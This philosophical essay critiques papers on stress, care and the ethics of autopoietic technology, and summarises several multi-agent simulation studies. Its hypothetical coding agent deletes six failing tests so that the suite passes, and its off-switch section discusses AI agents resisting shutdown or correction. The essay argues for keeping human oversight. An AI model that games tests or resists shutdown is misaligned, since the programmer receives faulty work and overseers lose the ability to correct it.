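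The embodiment paper proposes a research framework and reports no experiments. It cites simulations of agents that try to maximize the variety of their future actions and states. These agents received no reward for surviving, but they went straight to food when their energy was low and explored more freely at other times, because a dead agent has no future actions to vary. In another study the paper cites, agents that could see a partner's need helped only when that need was also part of their own drive. The simulations support the idea that mortality can produce self-preserving behavior. They cannot show that survival mattered to the agents, because the designers chose what the agents would maximize, and the agents would behave the same way whether or not survival mattered to them.

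It is also doubtful that care requires vulnerability. Someone who became invulnerable overnight would presumably still love their children. Vulnerability may explain how animals came to care, even if not every caring being needs it.

On the Heideggerian account, things matter to a being because its own existence is at stake. The Buddhist side of the SCI model offers a reason to reject this as a condition for care. A bodhisattva comes to care for everyone by ceasing to treat their own existence as special. The beings a bodhisattva helps have to be vulnerable, but nothing in the ideal seems to require that the bodhisattva be vulnerable too. Rejecting the condition would remove one reason for thinking that machines cannot care, but it would not by itself show that they can.

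### Machines and their maintainers

Doctor and colleagues partially answer the objection that machines do not maintain themselves. They acknowledge that artificial systems often rely on people to keep existing, and suggest that one may then want to consider the whole system, including the maintainer. A language model cannot repair its servers, but its engineers can, and its users pay for the repairs and electricity that keep it available to them. Varela would probably have called this system autonomous rather than autopoietic, but it is a loop in which people and technology sustain each other, as the 2023 abstract describes.

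It does not follow that the machine has any care of its own, because what is true of a whole may not be true of each part. For example, a patient might use a dialysis machine at home and look after it herself. She depends on the machine to stay alive, and it depends on her to keep working. The machine also pursues targets, since it regulates the flow and temperature of the fluid that cleans her blood. If it breaks down, that matters a great deal to her, but nothing about the arrangement suggests that it matters to the machine. The loop would work in the same way if all the care in it, in Rousse's sense, were hers.

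A system that includes the machine's maintainer produces itself and cares because the maintainer already does both. To show that the machine also cares, someone would need to find something that can go well or badly for the machine itself, apart from its effects on the people who use it.

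## Humans and technology as partners

The ethical argument in *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* starts from what agents are and ends with how people and machines should treat each other. In the order of the abstract, its steps are:

1. Every intelligent agent, whatever its material, has to respond to a mismatch it perceives between what is and what should be.
2. This need is evidence of an intrinsic link between ontology (the study of what exists) and ethics.
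3. Stress passes between humans and technology.
4. Human and technological loops can therefore integrate with each other.
5. Neither side should be subservient to the other, and integration and mutual respect should be the default between them.

The claim that stress passes between humans and technology is the easiest to accept, as long as "stress" keeps its technical meaning.

### Handing stress to a machine

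Doctor and colleagues wrote in 2022 that two systems need a protocol for one to pass its stress to the other, so that the signal leads to the right action. A person's instructions carry stress to an AI system, which can return some of it as feedback about errors and obstacles.

A programmer working with an AI agent can illustrate this, though neither paper uses the example. Her program fails 6 of its 20 tests, and she asks the agent to make them all pass. The agent might fix the code so that all 20 pass. Or it might get four of the six to pass and find that the last two contradict each other, because one expects the program to round a price up and the other expects it to round the same price down. No code can pass both, so the agent asks her which test is right. Only she can answer that, but it is a smaller problem than the one she gave the agent.

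The agent might also delete the six failing tests, so that all 14 remaining tests pass. If stress is measured by the number of failing tests, it falls from 6 to 0, just as it would if the agent had fixed the code. The faults are still there, and customers will eventually find them. The irrigation controller could also lower its stress without improving anything, but with stress transfer, the system that removes the signal may not be the one affected by the problem.

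Whether the deletion relieves the programmer's stress depends on how stress is defined, as with the controller's lowered target. A good protocol therefore has to cover the purpose of the tests as well as their results. In practice, programmers protect themselves by reading an agent's changes before accepting them.

Stress transfer is also too common to justify mutual respect by itself. A smoke alarm has a target (clean air) that it cannot reach alone, so it signals to the people in the house, who open a window. This fits the 2022 definition, and the alarm and the household form a feedback loop that protects both from fire, but nobody concludes that they owe the alarm respect. The argument needs a further premise about what kind of agent the other partner is.

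### From a target to an "ought"

A burglar at a locked door perceives a mismatch between how things are and how they should be for his purposes. He spends energy on closing the gap, and his skill with locks is a kind of intelligence, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to let him in. David Hume made the general point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he complained that writers on morality move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how.

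"Toward an Ethics of Autopoietic Technology" claims only "evidence of intrinsic links" between ontology and ethics, which is less than deriving one from the other. On a modest reading, this means that wherever there are agents, there are already standards by which things go well or badly for someone, and ethics begins with those standards. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do when standards conflict, as a burglar's and a householder's do. It also assumes that failing to meet a standard matters to the agent. If nothing matters to a thermostat, its set temperature is a standard only for the people in the room.

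The Buddhist teaching of no-self offers a way to move from pursuing one's own target to pursuing everyone's. The classic argument comes from Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, who reasoned that suffering has no owner, so if any suffering is worth preventing, all of it is.

This is a good argument for impartiality, but it assumes that suffering is worth preventing. Someone who stopped believing in selves could become equally indifferent to everybody. In *Altruism and Reality* (1998), the scholar Paul Williams objected that pain makes no sense without someone who feels it. Doctor and colleagues hope to help with long-standing questions, including whether genuine care is possible "in a world without real individuals", but their model doesn't answer that one.

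### Wide concern without kindness

Someone can also have very wide concerns and be hostile to everyone those concerns cover. The would-be subjugator and Māra are both like this, and the 2022 paper ranks them below the bodhisattva because they have less to measure and change.

This ranking contributes little to the ethics. At most, it makes malice less intelligent than kindness. The authors even describe the wish to turn all universes into nothing as narrow and dull, because its end state is so easy to imagine. That may be right, but fulfilling the wish would still harm anyone living in those universes.

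The argument that the subjugator's wants are few also describes his ends better than his means. To keep everyone subdued, he has to anticipate what each of them will do to get free. Doctor and colleagues explain practical concern as being "willing and able to spend energy to monitor and control", which describes a secret police force with a file on every citizen better than it describes most charities.

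The authors treat Māra partly as an impersonal principle, with counterparts in physics such as entropy, inertia and the finite speed of light. This makes him a weaker test of the theory, because a real rival to the bodhisattva would need intentions, which entropy lacks.

The bodhisattva is good because of the content of the vow, which is to give beings whatever will make them flourish. The size of a care light cone doesn't reflect that content. An engineer who tried to build AI with the largest possible cone could end up with any of these characters.

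### Moral duty in proportion to care

Doctor and colleagues use the example of a marriage to examine moral standing. If surgeons replace your spouse's kidney with an engineered one, your duties to your spouse presumably stay the same. They then ask whether those duties would change if surgeons replaced several organs, part of the brain and finally the whole brain, provided it works as before. No single operation seems to turn a person into a robot, so they conclude that neither material nor origin can determine what we owe someone. They also reject performance in particular areas, such as IQ tests, as a criterion because of advances in machine learning. They suggest looking instead at how much care a being can show towards others, either now or as a latent potential.

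The marriage example is a good argument against drawing a sharp line between people and machines. But the proposed replacement, which makes duty proportional to care, has a serious problem because some beings suffer a great deal and care about very little. An octopus that lives alone may feel intense pain and have no concern for any other octopus. A person with advanced dementia may have lost the ability to look after anyone. The clause about latent potential covers a newborn, but not the octopus or the person with dementia. Under this proposal, we would owe them less than a healthy, sociable adult, although they may need more.

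The bodhisattva's vow, by contrast, covers all sentient beings, including those who care only about themselves. Doctor and colleagues praise this concern for "all sentient beings" in the same section where they call for "proportional moral relationships", and the two are hard to combine.

The scale also gives odd results at the top. The vow alone makes a care light cone infinite, so if the scale were applied literally, a new bodhisattva would rank immeasurably above a neighbor who had made no vow. An AI system that sincerely adopted the vow would outrank nearly all humans, and people would have no obvious way to check whether it was sincere.

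The proposal is more sensible as a measure of responsibility. The 2022 authors want to know what we can expect of unfamiliar beings and what we owe them. A being's capacity for care matters a great deal to what we can expect of it, since a creature that cannot notice others cannot show them consideration. The capacity to suffer is a better guide to what we owe it.

The 2023 paper partly avoids the problem. Its abstract has no scale of care, and its default of mutual respect doesn't depend on how wide a being's concerns are. But its "expansive" ethics still starts from diverse, multiscale embodiments of intelligence, so it is unclear where a being that suffers greatly but has little intelligence belongs. It is also unclear where the expansion stops, since a cancer cell pursues goals and responds to stress, yet an oncologist owes it no respect.

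An agent's material and history are also worth examining because, if suffering matters, they can be evidence of it, even though neither matters in itself. A dog that whimpers has a nervous system much like ours and shares ancestors with us. A chatbot that describes its pain learned to do so from people's descriptions of theirs, so its words are weaker evidence than the same words from a person.

### Respect and the off switch

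The strongest reason for human authority over AI is that people cannot yet verify what a capable AI system is aiming at, and some mistakes are irreversible. Humans can loosen their control later, but if they give up the power to inspect, correct and switch off these systems, they may not be able to recover it. This reason doesn't depend on machines having a lower moral status.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which remain uncertain about what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to accept being switched off, since the decision to do so is evidence that it was about to do something people didn't want. Russell's machine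 is subservient in just the sense that "Toward an Ethics of Autopoietic Technology" rejects. It also resembles the bodhisattva, who wants only that others flourish, but it serves only humans rather than all beings.

A default of mutual respect is compatible, to some extent, with one partner having authority over the other. Senior surgeons supervise a trainee closely without thinking less of her as a person, and they give her more independence as she proves herself. The programmer can likewise take her agent's question about the contradictory tests seriously and still decide herself which test to keep.

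The comparison doesn't extend to shutting down an AI system, because no hospital may erase or rewrite its trainees. If an AI system has interests of its own, they count morally against human control over its existence. That control would also belong to particular people, such as a company's managers, whose aims may need checking too. These are reasons to limit human authority and make it accountable, but not to give it up while the machine's aims remain unknown. The 2023 abstract gives no conditions for departing from its default.

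The 2022 paper assumes some human authority. It recommends that we "create only beings with large, outward-facing compassion capacity", which lets humans decide which partners will exist.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* sharpens the conflict. It proposes mortal agents with a drive to persist, and concedes that they might resist shutdown. But it argues that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction because they share our priorities.

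"Toward an Ethics of Autopoietic Technology" also predicts that mortal agents would be cautious, because they would learn to avoid actions that cannot be undone. It defines a terminal state as one that is infinitely irreversible from the agent's own point of view. But an agent that regarded shutdown as terminal would have more reason to avoid it than anything else, so the caution that is supposed to make the agent safe would also make it hard to stop. Designers might reduce the problem by teaching the agent to expect a restart, though it would then be less mortal in the sense that is supposed to produce care.

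### Experiments on shared stress

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) ran simulations that come close to testing whether outward-facing sensors are enough to make an agent help others. They based the simplest one on capuchin monkeys, which share food with a neighbor through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. At every step, the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. A run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

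The Possessor learns by trial and error to reduce its "drive", which corresponds to stress. The drive is about 0.05 when its own energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- The Possessor knows and responds to only its own energy.
- It can also see the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy.
- It cannot see the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive counts towards its own, which they call affective empathy.
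- It has both kinds of empathy.

With the drives coupled, feeding a hungry Partner reduces the Possessor's drive by about 1.5 units, compared with about 2.9 when a hungry Possessor feeds itself. Yoshida and Man trained 20 Possessors in each condition. Those without coupling did not learn to help, even when they could see that the Partner was hungry. Coupled Possessors kept both agents alive much longer. The ones that could see the Partner's energy passed food more often when the Partner was hungry, while the rest passed it indiscriminately.

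In a harder version, the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor and infer the Partner's energy from an outward expression represented by five numbers. It learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, then applied the same relationship to the Partner's expressions. Runs averaged about 350 steps with perception of the Partner's state alone, 2,147 with coupling alone, and between 2,625 and 2,812 with both. A Partner that started at its target energy and never ate would last about 333 steps, so perception alone seems to have barely lengthened the runs.

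These simulations count against the idea that outward-facing sensors are enough, because an agent also needed the other's stress to be part of its own goal, and the researchers built that in. It is not very surprising that an agent helps when its goal includes another's welfare. One of the variety-maximizing simulations that the embodiment paper describes has a similar limitation. In it, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move more, but including the pet's states gave the agent a reason to help it.

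The experiments also don't show that self-interest can never lead to helping. The embodiment paper predicts that agents will protect others they need for their own long-term survival. But Yoshida and Man rewarded the agent for each fall in drive. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, those falls add up over a whole run to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the agent got no reward just for living longer.

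A third simulation did give agents a reason to keep each other alive, since an injured agent could not move and needed its partner to feed it. Without coupling, they still didn't learn to help. However, a future rescue was worth very little to them, because each agent had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident at each step and the training halved the value of a reward for roughly every 69 steps of delay.

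The limitation most relevant to humans and AI may be how the Possessor interpreted its Partner. Both agents produced expressions in exactly the same way, so the Possessor could understand its Partner by understanding itself. A person and a language model share no such mechanism, so a model that interpreted a person's distress by analogy with its own states could be badly wrong.

Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, modeled cells instead. Their simulated embryos were grids of two cell types that had to rearrange themselves into a smiling face. A cell was stressed if it was wrong for its position, and stressed cells tried to move to where they were needed, but cells already in the right place blocked them. In one population, a blocked cell could share its stress, which made its neighbors open a temporary channel for it. In another, cells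 could move but not share stress, and in a third they could not move at all. Shreesha and Levin selected and mutated the best embryos over 1,000 generations, and repeated the experiment ten times.

On a grid of 30 by 30 cells, the population that shared stress completed the face after about 400 generations. After 1,000 generations, the immobile population had reached a fitness of 0.975 out of 1, and the mobile population that did not share stress had reached 0.91. Sharing stress allowed cells to make thousands of swaps per generation, compared with about 100 without it. The advantage was less clear on a grid of 50 by 50, where no population completed the face and the fitness of the stress-sharing population was still rising back towards that of the immobile one at the end.

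This is indirect evidence for the 2023 paper. All the cells were working towards the same picture, and the neighbors lost nothing by opening a channel, because they kept their places. Shreesha and Levin also programmed the response to shared stress, which they describe as "coercion" of the neighboring cell. Levin had written earlier, in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, that stress signals hold a body together because its parts cannot easily ignore them. Such signals may be a good way to build an embryo, but partners who respect each other need to be able to refuse.

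### The authors' later work

Four weeks after the 2023 paper appeared online, Doctor began a second Templeton-funded project at the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves. The Templeton World Charity Foundation lists the project, *Human Flourishing through Models of Care and Intelligence*, as running from 28 July 2023 to 28 June 2024. Its premise, that AI cannot emulate human intelligence unless it has the capacity for care, was stronger than anything in the 2023 abstract. The team planned to work toward an AI agent with the characteristics of a bodhisattva and to bring AI researchers together with Buddhist scholars and teachers. They expected a final meeting in the Himalayas to lead to a book or a special journal issue, and they also wanted to present the ideas as stories for the tech sector and the general public.

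Levin's work with Shreesha returned to shared stress among cells. In 2025, the embodiment paper cited the SCI paper to support a new role for stress in AI, as a signal of how deeply an agent should change how it acts. If the same six tests still failed after many small repairs, the persistent stress would give the programmer's agent a reason to stop patching the code and reconsider the design.
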